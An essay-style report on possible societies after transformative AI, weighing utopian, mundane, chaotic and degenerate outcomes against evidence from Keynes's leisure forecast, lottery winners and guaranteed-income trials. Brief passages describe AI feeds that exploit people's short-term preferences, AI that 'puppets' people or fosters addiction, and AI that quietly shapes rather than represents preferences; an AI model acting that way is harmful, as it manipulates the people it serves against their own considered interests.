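# What Society Might Become After Transformative AI: Utopian, Mundane, Chaotic and Degenerate Outcomes

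## The question, the possible outcomes and how people predict them

Suppose machines supply a household with everything it needs, including food, a warm house, medical care, transport and lessons for the children, so that nobody in it has to earn a living. What do its members do with their days, and what does a society of such households become? They might take up astronomy and sit on the town council. They might watch short videos until two in the morning, quarrel with the neighbours over whose garden is larger, or go on doing jobs that nobody strictly needs. Economists, philosophers and the heads of AI companies have given very different answers.

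Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) as AI that brings on a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser later reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encounter this definition misunderstand it. The decline in farming shows how large such a transition is. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and the share is now in the low single digits, according to *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. A technology that left most people in roughly the same occupations, as email did, would fall well short of the definition.

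AI has not yet changed society on that scale, but it has advanced considerably. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later the communities around Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check, certified the proof's 17 million lines as correct. Looking after a household also requires machines that can do physical work, such as laying bricks and changing dressings. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei thought people would probably keep an advantage in physical work for a significant time, but by 2026 he doubted that this would help them much.

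Abundance is a state in which machines make most goods and services so cheaply that nearly everyone could have plenty of them, though cheap production does not settle who gets them. The question about the household is based on the assumptions that humans survive the arrival of such machines and that abundance reaches most of them, and neither is guaranteed. The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh, in a column for *Arab News*, argues that the owners of the machines will have to share, since a society where many people have no income would break down. That argument works only if the people without an income can still make trouble for the people with one. Amodei worries that they can't, and one of the cases for a chaotic future starts from the same doubt. In his view, democracy depends on the population as a whole being necessary to the economy, and citizens who are no longer needed may lose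 their hold on government. He points out that John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of American GDP, and that the richest fortune in early 2026 was already a larger share.

### Five outcomes

In an enlightened post-scarcity society, abundance is widely shared and most people, still recognisably human, choose to spend their free time on learning, art, civic life and care for others. One household might include a former electrician who restores church organs, a daughter in her third year of Sanskrit, and a grandmother whose neighbour sits with her every afternoon because he likes to. Every rich country already has some people who live like this, and the forecast is that they will become the majority.

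A utopian outcome is a future in which life is far better than any life today, usually because human abilities and wants have changed. The philosopher David Pearce, for instance, wants to re-engineer the biology of pain and low mood so that differences between degrees of bliss would guide people's behavior. His proposal appears in *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of hopeful proposals on the Effective Altruism Forum ("AGI" is AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities). Nick Bostrom has written a book about a world in which every practical problem has been solved.

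In the mundane outcome, the world is richer, but work, status, family and entertainment continue in familiar forms. People still go to work planning weddings or coaching tennis, and families still argue about who should visit the grandparents. The economist Alex Imas forecasts an economy like this, in which people pay for a service partly because a human performs it.

In a chaotic outcome, competition, conflict or selection shapes the future, rather than anyone's wishes. Selection is the process by which groups, habits or institutions that grow faster come to dominate, whether or not anyone wants them to. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to a sect whose couples each have seven children, all of whom stay in it, while couples outside have one. Each generation, the sect grows sevenfold relative to everyone else, so it becomes a majority after four generations, or a little over a century,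 even if nobody outside it wants its rules.

In a degenerate outcome, people get what they choose, but they choose passive pleasure, compulsion or petty rivalry that they would not endorse on reflection. Amodei asks whether most people could end up addicted to AI in some way. He also imagines AI systems that "puppet" people by watching their every move and telling them what to do and say. These people would lead good lives by outward measures but would have no freedom or pride in what they had done.

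These futures could coexist. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes one proposal, the "stratified utopia", in which people who care about family, parties and sacred places keep Earth and its surroundings, while those with stranger and larger ambitions get distant galaxies. Because the groups want different things, each might get about 99% of what it wants. The scheme works only if their wants stay different and no group takes control of whatever mechanism divides up the space.

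### Who gets to call a life degenerate

"Degenerate" is a value judgement, so it depends on a standard. That standard could come from the person living the life or from an ideal that others apply to it.

The first standard depends on the difference between revealed and considered preferences. A revealed preference is what an observer infers a person wants from their choices. A considered preference is what the person would want after informed and careful reflection. A man who scrolls through videos for three hours every night has a revealed preference for scrolling. If, rested and well informed, he would rather have spent those hours playing his guitar, his considered preference is for the guitar. Sam Altman (2025), who runs OpenAI, makes the same distinction in *The Gentle Singularity*. He calls social media feeds an example of misaligned AI and writes that the algorithms understand people's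 short-term preferences very well, but exploit something in the brain that overrides their long-term ones.

By the second standard, some ways of living are better than others, whatever the people living them think. The two standards give different results for a woman who plays strategy games for ten hours a day, has thought honestly about all the objections, and is content. By her own considered preference, her life is not degenerate. Someone who believes people should develop a wider range of abilities, or be useful to others, would say she is wasting it. The activity alone doesn't settle whether a life is degenerate. Amodei, for example, lists video games among his pleasures, along with swimming and talking to friends, and few people would call his life passive.

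The definition of a degenerate outcome given above uses the person's own standard, so it doesn't require ranking poetry above pinball. But nobody can observe a considered preference. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed that a powerful AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, but it is hard to see how anyone would check the answer. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* adds that it is hard to distinguish an AI that represents a person's preferences from one that quietly shapes them. Proposals can also reintroduce an outside standard. Amodei wants AI models to serve their users' long-term interests "in a way thoughtful people would endorse", and those people need not be the users.

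### What the company leaders expect, and who doubts them

Amodei comes closest to predicting an enlightened society. He thinks that meaning comes mostly from human relationships, and that it is a mistake to find a task pointless because an AI could do it better. He points out that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and this doesn't seem to bother them much. People could spend years on a very difficult project, much as they now found companies or try to become film actors. He also expects simple intuitions about fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy to accumulate and pull societies towards democracy and Enlightenment values, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency".

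Amodei thinks the economic question is harder than the question of meaning. He expects the current economic system to stop making sense once AI is cheap and good enough at everything. The possible replacements he suggests include a large basic income and an economy run by AI systems, which would give people resources for whatever the systems judge worth rewarding. He says he does not know whether the world he describes is realistic. Two years later, he still thought people could find purpose in projects they love, provided society breaks the link between self-worth and economic value, but he acknowledged that society might handle this badly.

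Altman expects a more familiar future, in which intelligence and energy become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s but people still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He says a subsistence farmer of a thousand years ago would call many present jobs fake. He hopes that jobs a thousand years from now will look even more fake, and has no doubt that the people doing them will find them important. This closely matches the mundane outcome, although he expects some people to "plug in" to brain-computer interfaces. Altman and Pachocki (2026) later wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that automating everything would be "unfulfilling" as well as dangerous, and that a key long-term role for people will be deciding what is worth doing. They give no evidence that full automation would be unfulfilling, which is a prediction about human psychology.

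Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, promises the most goods and is the least sure what people will do with them. He told a Paris conference in May 2024 that, in a benign scenario, probably nobody will have a job, there will be "universal high income" with no shortage of goods or services, and anyone who wants to work can do so as a kind of hobby. He gave this scenario an 80% chance, according to Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'*. In *Master Plan Part IV* (2025), Tesla sets a goal of eliminating scarcity and plans for humanoid robots to give people back time for what they love. Musk also guesses that money will stop being relevant if AI and robotics keep improving for long enough (Fortune, 2026).

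For the nearer term, Musk wants the American government to send out cheques. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Advocates Universal High Income Government Checks* (2026) reproduces his April 2026 post, in which he argues that prices will not rise because machines will increase the supply of goods by far more than the cheques increase the supply of money. In another post, quoted in Straight Arrow's *Elon Musk wants the government to pay you*, he says that everyone will be able to have whatever they want, but that it is "less clear how we will find meaning".

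All three men sell the technology, which is a reason to trust their optimism about it less. They know more than almost anyone about what the next generation of AI can do, but not about how people behave when they have decades of free time.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* argues more specifically that the leaders' "cure cancer, solve energy" picture leaves the hard questions unaddressed. One of these concerns positional goods, whose value depends on having more or better than others, so growth cannot give them to everyone. If ten families want the only house on a lake, doubling all their incomes lets each of them bid twice as much, but nine still go without it. Likewise, only one person can be the best violinist in town. Abundance reduces rivalry over ordinary goods, since hardly anyone would fight for a tenth coat, but it doesn't reduce rivalry over rank.

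Positional goods are also a problem for the forecast that money will stop mattering. Homes on the lake would still have to be allocated somehow, if not by price then by queue, lottery or influence. Rafizadeh expects people to keep competing for status from a higher baseline, because someone with free housing and a generous dividend may still want more than their neighbour has. He adds that people who lose the daily structure of work risk boredom and aimless distraction unless they learn new habits. Both claims are plausible, but he offers no data for either.

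The hopeful writers on the forums say surprisingly little about daily life. Most of the visions in the survey concern who holds power and how groups with different values can live together. An exception is Gavin Leech's "transnormalism", the observation that people already use antidepressants, weight-loss drugs and hormones, mostly to become more normal, that is, healthier, steadier and better-looking. If that habit lasts, people might use tools for redesigning human nature in the same way, and the world might stay mundane.

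Other forum writers doubt that they would enjoy even the good version. They like explaining things to people, being useful to friends and taking pride in a skill, and they fear that superhuman machines would make these things pointless. The usual reply is that people kept playing chess after computers beat them at it, but this example is less relevant to being useful, because chess was always a game.

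### The inference behind the forecasts

These writers disagree about the destination, but they tend to get there by the same route. Amodei notices that he enjoys cycling up a mountain though others are faster, and infers that people will be fine without economically useful work. Rafizadeh notices how people compare themselves with others on social media, and infers that envy will outlast scarcity. Written out, the argument has three premises:

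1. Present choices reveal what people want.
2. Those wants will persist under abundance.
3. What society becomes follows from what its members want.

An optimist and a pessimist can accept all three and still disagree, because their predictions depend heavily on which present choices they start from, such as singing in amateur choirs or playing slot machines.

Each premise is also open to doubt, partly for reasons the company leaders give themselves. If feeds override what people want in the long run, as Altman believes, then hours of scrolling are poor evidence of what people want, and the first premise needs at least a correction. He also expects people to find "new things to want", which is hard to reconcile with the second premise. Amodei suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought life meaningless without the hunt, and would have imagined modern society to be devoid of purpose.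 He means this as reassurance, but if people are that bad at imagining life after a great change, his own forecast is less reliable too, as are the gloomy ones.

The third premise can fail even when the other two hold. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes that some ways of life might outcompete and crowd out others even if everyone remains free to leave. Something similar happens on a small scale when people compete for rank. Every family on a street may want its evenings free but still send its children to a cram school because the others do.

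## Keynes's 1930 forecast of a fifteen-hour week

One forecast of life under abundance is old enough to check. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes described the world of a hundred years later, when earning a living would no longer be most people's main problem. Keynes first gave the essay as a talk in 1928, to audiences that included a school essay society, and expanded it into a lecture in June 1930, when the Depression had begun. He had company. The engineer Charles Steinmetz and the designer Buckminster Fuller made similar forecasts, according to The Roots of Progress' *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?*

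### What Keynes predicted

Keynes based his forecast on compound growth, which he illustrated with the treasure that Francis Drake stole from Spain in 1580. Queen Elizabeth invested about £40,000 of her share, and at 3¼% a year that sum would have grown to roughly the £4 billion that Britain held abroad in 1930. He reckoned that capital growing at 2% a year would increase about seven and a half times in a century, and that technical efficiency was improving by more than 1% a year. He concluded that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in 2030 as in 1930, which requires annual growth of 1.4% to 2.1%.

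He then divided human needs into two kinds. People feel absolute needs, such as hunger, whatever their neighbours have. They feel relative needs only because meeting those needs makes them feel superior to others. Keynes thought that relative needs might be insatiable, but that people could satisfy their absolute needs and would then prefer to put their energy into something other than getting richer. The whole forecast depends on this argument, but he did not try to estimate how much of what people buy meets each kind of need.

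Keynes meant the fifteen-hour week more as a remedy for a shortage of work than as an estimate of how much work would be necessary, though readers often take it as the latter. He thought there would be less work than people wanted, because the "old Adam" in them would need some in order to be content, so they would share out what was left in three-hour shifts. He also expected people to see the love of money for its own sake as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity", a case for specialists in mental disease, but he thought avarice would be too useful to give up for at least another hundred years.

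Keynes also worried about what people would do with their freedom. He thought people had evolved to struggle for survival, and he dreaded asking them to give up the habit within a few decades. He expected a general "nervous breakdown" like the one he saw among wealthy wives, who no longer had to cook or mend and could find nothing they liked better. He called the rich the "advance guard" of the age of leisure and found their example depressing, because he thought most of those without duties or ties had failed badly at it. Despite this evidence, he felt sure that everyone else would do better with a little more experience.

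### Incomes and hours since 1930

Keynes's income forecast was very good. *Why Are We Still Working This Hard?* (Stella, 2026) puts American output per person in 2024 at 7.8 times its 1930 level, near the top of Keynes's range with six years of the forecast period left. Britain grew more slowly than most rich countries, but its income per person in 2011 was a little over five times the 1931 level, according to *The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021). Keynes had assumed no important wars and no important increase in population, but his forecast held despite the Second World War and a roughly fourfold increase in the world's population.

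Working hours fell much less than Keynes expected. British men worked about 2,500 hours a year (48 a week) in 1931 and 1,840 (35 a week) in 2011. A fifteen-hour week would be 780 hours a year.

Crafts argues that the working week is the wrong measure because it leaves out retirement. He multiplies annual hours by the number of years a 20-year-old man could expect to live before retiring. In 1931 that was 42.4 years at 2,500 hours, or 106,100 hours of paid work. In 2011 it was 43 years at 1,840 hours, or about 79,200. A 20-year-old man in 2011 could also expect to live 12 years longer and to be retired for 16 years instead of fewer than five, so his lifetime hours outside paid work were 58% higher. Crafts calculates that Keynes's forecast would have implied a rise of only 53%, assuming a fifteen-hour week, retirement at 65 and the modest gains in life expectancy that experts of the 1930s predicted.

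On this measure, people gained more free time than Keynes's forecast would have implied, but they spent much of it on housework. Married women took paid jobs, and men did more at home.

| Share of a 20-year-old man's remaining waking hours | 1931 | 2011 | Lifetime version of Keynes's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 38.5% | 22.8% | 12.0% |
| Housework and other unpaid work | 4.4% | 12.8% | 4.4% |
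| Leisure | 57.1% | 64.4% | 83.6% |

The housework figure for 1931 is an educated guess, and the calculation leaves out women altogether.

Ramey and Francis (2009) covered everyone in the United States aged 14 and over, and found even less change. From 1930 to 2005, labour productivity rose by 460% and weekly leisure by 3%. The average worker's week shrank from 53 hours in 1900 to under 38 in 2005, but so many more women had jobs that people aged 25 to 54 did as much paid work per head in 2005 as in 1900. Younger people worked less, but school took up nearly all the time this freed. People over 65 gained the most, with about 14 more hours of leisure a week. Lifetime leisure grew by almost half, nearly all of it because people lived longer.

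Aguiar and Hurst (2007), in *Measuring Trends in Leisure*, find a larger gain than Ramey and Francis. From time diaries, they estimate that between 1965 and 2003 leisure rose by six to nine hours a week for American men, who did less paid work, and by four to eight hours for women, who did less housework. Part of the difference between the two papers arises because Aguiar and Hurst start later, leave out retired people and adjust for changes in the make-up of the population. Their preferred measure also counts all childcare as leisure, while Ramey and Francis count only playing with and talking to children. By either estimate, the gain is far short of the 33 hours a week that Keynes's forecast would have given a British man.

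In 1965 Americans with more and less education had about the same amount of leisure, but the less educated gained more over the next four decades. In Britain, highly educated men did less paid work than other men in 1974 but slightly more in 2014. In 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), full-time workers in the top quarter of earnings had 3.7 hours of leisure a day and those in the bottom quarter had 4.2. The average for everyone aged 15 and over was 5.2 hours, half of it spent watching television. Between 2015 and 2025, socialising fell from 41 minutes a day to 35, and games and leisure computer use rose from 25 minutes to 37.

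Few people yet regard the love of money as an illness, a change Keynes expected in 2030 or later.

### Why people kept working

Economists usually begin with what free time costs in lost pay. If a woman's wage rises from £10 to £50 an hour, she can afford more afternoons off, which leads her to work less (the income effect). But a four-hour afternoon off now costs her £200 in lost pay instead of £40, which leads her to work more (the substitution effect). Keynes assumed that the income effect would be larger. Ramey and Francis infer from the nearly flat trend in leisure that the two roughly cancelled out.

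In their working paper, Aguiar and Hurst give a small model of which effect wins. A person divides her time between paid work, pure leisure that no purchase can replace, and activities such as feeding a family, which take both time and bought goods. Let w be her hourly wage, δ the weight (between 0 and 1) that she gives to the mixed activities rather than to pure leisure, and σ a measure of how easily goods can replace time in them. The share of her time that she spends in paid work is then:

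L = δ / (1 + w^(1−σ))

If σ is above 1, perhaps because a takeaway is nearly as good as a home-cooked dinner, she works more as her wage rises. If σ is below 1, because a boat is no use without a free weekend to sail it, she works less, and her hours approach zero at a high enough wage. Keynes's forecast in effect assumed that σ is below 1.

This explanation fits the fact that high earners now have the least leisure. But Aguiar and Hurst point out the puzzle that Americans took more leisure as they got richer over time, even though richer Americans take less at any one time. A model with only these two effects has trouble producing both patterns. And saying that the effects cancelled out largely restates that leisure didn't change much.

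Keynes also underestimated how much there would be to buy. According to Wooldridge's *AI proves 100-year prediction*, the economic historian Robert Fogel found that food, shelter and clothing made up 74% of American consumers' spending in 1875, and that by 1995 leisure activities made up 68%. Absolute needs shrank as a share of the budget, much as Keynes expected, but people kept earning to pay for other things. The figures don't show whether people wanted these things for their own sake, because of advertising, or because their neighbours had them.

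A long retirement is one of the new wants, and it is expensive. A British man of 65 could expect to live another 11.4 years in 1931 and 18.3 years in 2011, so he needed about 1.6 times as much saved to maintain the same standard of living. Crafts thinks this is an important reason people didn't cut their hours further when they were younger. Some older needs also became more expensive. Shaw gives the example of American health care in *AI alone cannot shorten the work week*. Hospitals have to raise pay to keep staff who could earn more elsewhere, even if each nurse looks after no more patients than before, so the price of care goes up.

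Rivalry over rank is an explanation that was available to Keynes, who said that relative needs might have no limit. The best-known evidence is a 1998 survey by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway of 257 students, faculty and staff at Harvard's school of public health. Respondents chose between earning $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same. About half chose the first, giving up half of their real income to be ahead of others. Far fewer would give up holiday time to have more of it than others. If people care more about their rank in income than in free time, each has a reason to work a little longer than the rest, but nobody's rank improves if everyone does so.

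People at one Harvard school are hardly typical. In *Revisiting Positional Choice*, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024) asked 1,552 people in Germany similar questions, with "no preference" as an option. For income, people could choose a world where they got €3,000 a month and others got €2,000, or one where they got €4,000 and others got €6,000. About 33% chose to be ahead on income and 25% chose to be ahead on leisure. Those who often compared themselves with others were more likely to want to be ahead, so the answers probably do reflect rivalry. For leisure, however, this link was not statistically significant after controlling for other attitudes. Some people seem to have chosen the world with longer working hours simply because they believe in hard work.

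An eight-point gap between income and leisure does little to explain a missing 20 hours a week. People also give up nothing when they pick an imaginary world. Experiments on exclusivity, in which people pay more for an object when others have to go without it, are better evidence that the motive is real, but they don't measure how many hours anyone works because of it.

Another view is that most people never got the extra money. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, the well-off took most of the productivity gains from the 1980s onwards, when working hours also stopped falling. Stella calculates that Americans now need 16 hours to produce what took them 40 in 1973, and that the gains from 18 of the 24 hours saved never reached ordinary pay. The timing fits reasonably well, since Ramey and Francis estimate that leisure among Americans aged 25 to 54 rose by five hours a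 week up to 1980 and then fell back to its 1900 level.

Unequal economic gains may well have kept cleaners and drivers working long hours. But they can't explain why surgeons and lawyers, who benefited from those gains, increased their hours instead of cutting them.

It's also possible that many people like their jobs. In a 1985 American survey that Ramey and Francis use, people rated their enjoyment of different activities out of ten. Work got 7.0, just below hobbies at 7.3 and television at 7.8, and far above cleaning the house at 4.9. Someone who swaps an hour of work for an hour of television gains less than a point. They would gain more by playing sport, which got 9.2, yet Americans spend only about 20 minutes a day on sport and exercise. However, we can't infer much about the eighth hour of the day from a score for work as a whole, and few employees can choose to stop after the third.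 From 2015 to 2019, more than 2,500 workers in Iceland had their hours cut with no loss of pay, and their well-being improved, according to Financial Express' *Why are we still working so much?* They apparently hadn't been working the longer hours for enjoyment, but we can't tell from the trial whether they would have given up pay for the extra time.

My guess would be that no single explanation is enough.

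### When an hour of work earns nothing

Business leaders are making Keynes's forecast again. Shaw reports that Altman has called for a four-day week, while Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase expects three and a half days and Bill Gates as few as two. Shaw expects higher costs and more consumption to absorb most of the gain unless the structure of the economy changes. Schawbel, who has studied the four-day week for years, doesn't believe the leaders either in *AI will not give you Fridays off* (2026). These doubts are reasonable if AI makes workers more productive and employers still pay them for their time. They are less relevant if machines become so cheap and capable that hardly anyone will pay for human work.

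In that case, the woman who gave up £200 for an afternoon off would give up nothing, so the substitution effect would disappear. If she kept receiving an income from another source, she wouldn't need to save for retirement either.

The other explanations would still apply in altered forms. People would still want new things, but couldn't get them by working longer. They would still compete for rank, and competing over marathon times could take as many hours as a job. The division of the gains would matter more than it does now, because nobody would have a wage to fall back on. People who enjoy their work could keep doing it, unless they enjoy it because it is useful.

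The failure of the leisure forecast is therefore weak evidence that people would turn down leisure under abundance, because most of the people in these statistics gave up pay whenever they took time off. People whose income doesn't depend on working are more useful to study. They include lottery winners, the old upper classes and pensioners, who are by far the largest group.

Pensioners have not had the nervous breakdown that Keynes feared. Crafts cites British surveys from 2011 to 2015 in which average life satisfaction was 7.8 out of 10 at age 65 and 7.7 at 85, higher than at any age between 20 and 65. But most pensioners have not turned to learning and the arts either. Americans aged 65 to 74 had 6.9 hours of leisure a day in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and spent 4.2 of them watching television and 28 minutes reading. They socialised for 33 minutes a day, slightly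 less than people ten years younger. Pensioners are an imperfect guide to a society without work, since many are in poor health and most can feel that they have earned a rest, unlike a 30-year-old who has never had a job.

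## Lottery winners, guaranteed incomes and a town without work

Pensioners have money, free time and an accepted reason for not working all at once, so we can't tell from their contentment which one matters. Other groups have gained or lost money, free time and a recognised place in society in different combinations, so we can roughly separate the effects by comparing them.

| Group | Money | Free time | Recognised place |
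|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | Often much more | As much more as they choose to take | Mostly unchanged |
| People in guaranteed-income trials | Somewhat more, usually for one to three years | As much more as they can afford | Mostly unchanged |
| Cherokee families with casino dividends | Somewhat more, with no end date | As much more as they can afford | Mostly unchanged |
| The unemployed of Marienthal, 1931 | Much less | Far more, against their will | Lost |
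| People in Marienthal's job guarantee, from 2020 | More | Less | Regained |

### Lottery prizes

Comparing rich people with poor people is a bad way to find out how money affects people. A surgeon may be content because of her salary, or because the steady temperament that got her through medical school also makes her content. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago explains that researchers need a change in wealth that is as good as random and that happens to one person rather than to the whole economy. Lotteries provide this because, among people who bought the same number of tickets for the same draw, only luck separates the winners from the losers. If the winners later work less, the prize is the reason. However, the results apply to people who play lotteries, who may not be typical.

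The belief that winning the lottery doesn't make people happier comes largely from a 1978 paper by the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 22 winners of the Illinois state lottery, 22 people who had not won, and 29 people who had been paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0 on average and the non-winners at 3.8. The winners also reported less pleasure from ordinary things such as eating breakfast or hearing a joke (3.3 against 3.8). Brickman and his colleagues suggested that people get used to good luck, and that small pleasures seem duller in comparison.

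The sample was far too small to support the popular conclusion. If people's answers typically differed from the average by about one point, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.8. Also, nobody had measured the winners' happiness before they won.

*Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) had much better data. They surveyed a large sample of Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw and compared winners of large prizes with matched players. The winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the difference showed no sign of fading for over a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

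One question asked how satisfied people were with their lives overall, and another asked how happy they were. The mental health index covered such things as anxiety, trouble sleeping and whether people felt important, according to the Swedish Institute for Social Research's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*. Much of the gain in life satisfaction seems to have come from satisfaction with personal finances. So the winners judged their lives to be better, with good reason, but didn't feel much better from day to day. People living in abundance might likewise rate their society highly but be in much the same mood as people are now.

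Winners also work less, though most don't stop. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, reports that Swedish winners' earnings fell modestly, right away, and stayed lower. The drop was similar for men and women and across education levels. The paper's model implies that a 20-year-old who receives an extra 100 kronor of unearned income will earn about 17 kronor less over a lifetime, and that a 60-year-old, who has few working years left, will earn about 4 kronor less.

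Americans seem to respond more strongly. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) estimates that an extra dollar of unearned income in a given period reduces a household's earnings by about 50 cents. The household also pays about 10 cents less tax on its earnings, so its after-tax earnings fall by about 40 cents, and it spends the other 60 cents of the dollar. Part of the gap between the two countries arises because the Swedish figures cover a lifetime and the American one covers a single period.

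In both countries, people use some of a windfall to work less. But earnings records don't show how they spend the extra time, so a winner who has cut her hours could be learning the cello or watching television.

### A thousand dollars a month

The research organisation OpenResearch ran a trial to answer that question. Altman, who had argued that new technology might make a basic income necessary, helped to fund it (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026, *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*). The main results are in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised September 2025).

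Two charities in Illinois and Texas enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 whose household incomes were no more than three times the federal poverty line. The average household income was about $29,900 a year. From November 2020, a random 1,000 of them received $1,000 a month for three years, to use however they liked. This came to about 40% of the average household's income. The other 2,000 received $50 a month as the control group. About 96% of the participants were still answering the main survey near the end, a very high rate for a trial of this kind.

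Recipients worked about 1.4 hours a week less than the control group, or 12 minutes a day. The share with a job fell by 3.9 percentage points, and partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did. For each dollar received, the household earned about 29 cents less. Most of the reduction came from people being out of work for longer, rather than from workers going home earlier. This is consistent with few employees being able to choose their hours. At the start of the trial, 44% of those with jobs said they would prefer to work more or fewer hours.

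Participants used a phone app to record their days in 15-minute blocks, on one random weekday and one random weekend day each month. The freed time went mostly to leisure, with some to travel other than commuting. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Participants spent less time with their bosses, but there was otherwise little or no change in the company they kept.

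Twelve minutes a day is too little time to learn Sanskrit, but that figure is an average over all the recipients, and most of the free time belonged to the few who had stopped working. If each of them had spent their former 40-hour work week studying, the group's average study time would have risen by about an hour and a half a week, which the diaries should have picked up.

Education records show little change. Economists whom the team asked to forecast the results expected enrolment in college or other formal courses to rise by between 2.5 and 4.4 percentage points, but the estimated rise in the final year was 0.2 points. Recipients in their twenties may have studied a little more and older ones a little less, but neither change was statistically significant. Recipients became more interested in starting a business but did not start significantly more businesses. Those they did start were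 small, such as T-shirt printing or a vending machine in an apartment block. The payments also had no effect on political participation, the closest the trial came to measuring civic life.

Recipients spent nearly all of the money. After correcting for under-reported spending, the team estimates that they spent 44 to 55 cents of each dollar on things that are soon used up, such as food and outings, and 21 to 26 cents on longer-lasting goods, according to Miller in *New Research*. They put almost none of it towards reducing debt.

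Well-being rose in the first year, was back near the control group's level in the second, and was slightly lower by the end, though the difference was not statistically significant. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern for stress. Recipients went to hospitals and dentists more often, but neither their own reports nor clinical tests showed better physical health, and their mental health was no better after the first year. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents spent more on their children and supervised them more closely. These parents also noticed more stress and developmental difficulties in their children, possibly because they were watching them more.

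This is disappointing for anyone who expected people to study more once they had the money, but it is weak evidence of decline. The recipients rested a little more, and many of them had low-paid jobs and young children. Three years of payments is also a short time to change a life, especially for someone who will need a job again when the payments stop.

### Other trials, including a more encouraging one

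American cities and charities have run many smaller trials. Corinth and Mayhew, of the free-market American Enterprise Institute, count 122 between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Thirty of the trials assigned the money at random and published results on employment. In those thirty, the share of recipients with a job rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

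That average is misleading, because half of the thirty trials paid 151 people or fewer, and an average of 37% of participants dropped out of the trials with available figures. In the four trials with at least 500 recipients, employment fell by an average of 3.2 points, close to the OpenResearch result. But large trials can also be flawed. Los Angeles paid 3,202 people $1,000 a month for a year, more than three times as many people as OpenResearch, but lost track of 55% of its original sample.

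A German trial had happier results. From June 2021, the charity Mein Grundeinkommen gave 107 people €1,200 a month for three years, and researchers compared them with 1,580 others. All were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and were not unemployed at the start. The recipients kept working about 40 hours a week on average, and more of them changed jobs or began studying, sometimes alongside a job, according to the broadcaster DW. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues also found that the recipients slept better, gave more to others and spent more time with friends.

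Their well-being improved, and the gains were stable throughout. Life satisfaction rose by 0.42 standard deviations, mental health by 0.35 and sense of purpose by 0.25, according to the researcher Jürgen Schupp in *Debunking the social hammock myth*, an interview published by UBIE, a network that campaigns for basic income. A gain of 0.42 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the control group to about its 66th percentile. WU Vienna's *Long-term study finds stable labor supply and lasting gains in well-being* (2026) presents the trial as evidence against the fear that people would stop working.

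The trial was too small to rule out a modest fall in work. If about nine in ten of these people would have had jobs anyway, chance could easily move the share employed among the 107 recipients by three points in either direction, so a fall like the one in the OpenResearch trial might not show up. The gains in life satisfaction and mental health are too large to dismiss as chance.

The gains may have lasted in Germany and faded in America because the Germans saved about 37% of the money, while the Americans saved almost nothing. The Swedish lottery winners' lasting satisfaction was also largely satisfaction with their finances. People may get used to spending more but still value knowing that they could afford to fix a broken boiler or leave a bad employer. However, the German recipients were also better off to begin with, had no children at home and lived in a country with a stronger safety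 net, and any of these could explain the difference.

In the late 1960s and 1970s, the American and Canadian governments tested a negative income tax, which guarantees families a minimum income and withdraws it gradually as they earn more. Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?*, reanalysed the data on couples and found much larger reductions in work than the slight ones textbooks had long described. Women's employment fell by 17–26% in New Jersey and Manitoba and their hours by 32–36%. For men in Denver, Manitoba and the Pennsylvania part of the New Jersey trial, the fall was 6–10%.

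Much of the change came from data that earlier researchers had thrown away or never seen. *Newly unearthed records rewrite the history of North America's basic income experiments* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in Winnipeg the two economists enlarged the sample by 65%, to 821 couples, by copying paper records by hand. The Journal of Public Economics has since published the study.

These families had reason to work less both because they had more money and because each dollar they earned reduced their payment. If the government withdraws 50 cents for every dollar earned, an hour of work at $10 adds only $5 to a family's income. That makes the trials a poor test of how extra money alone affects work, but it brings them closer to a world in which human work earns little.

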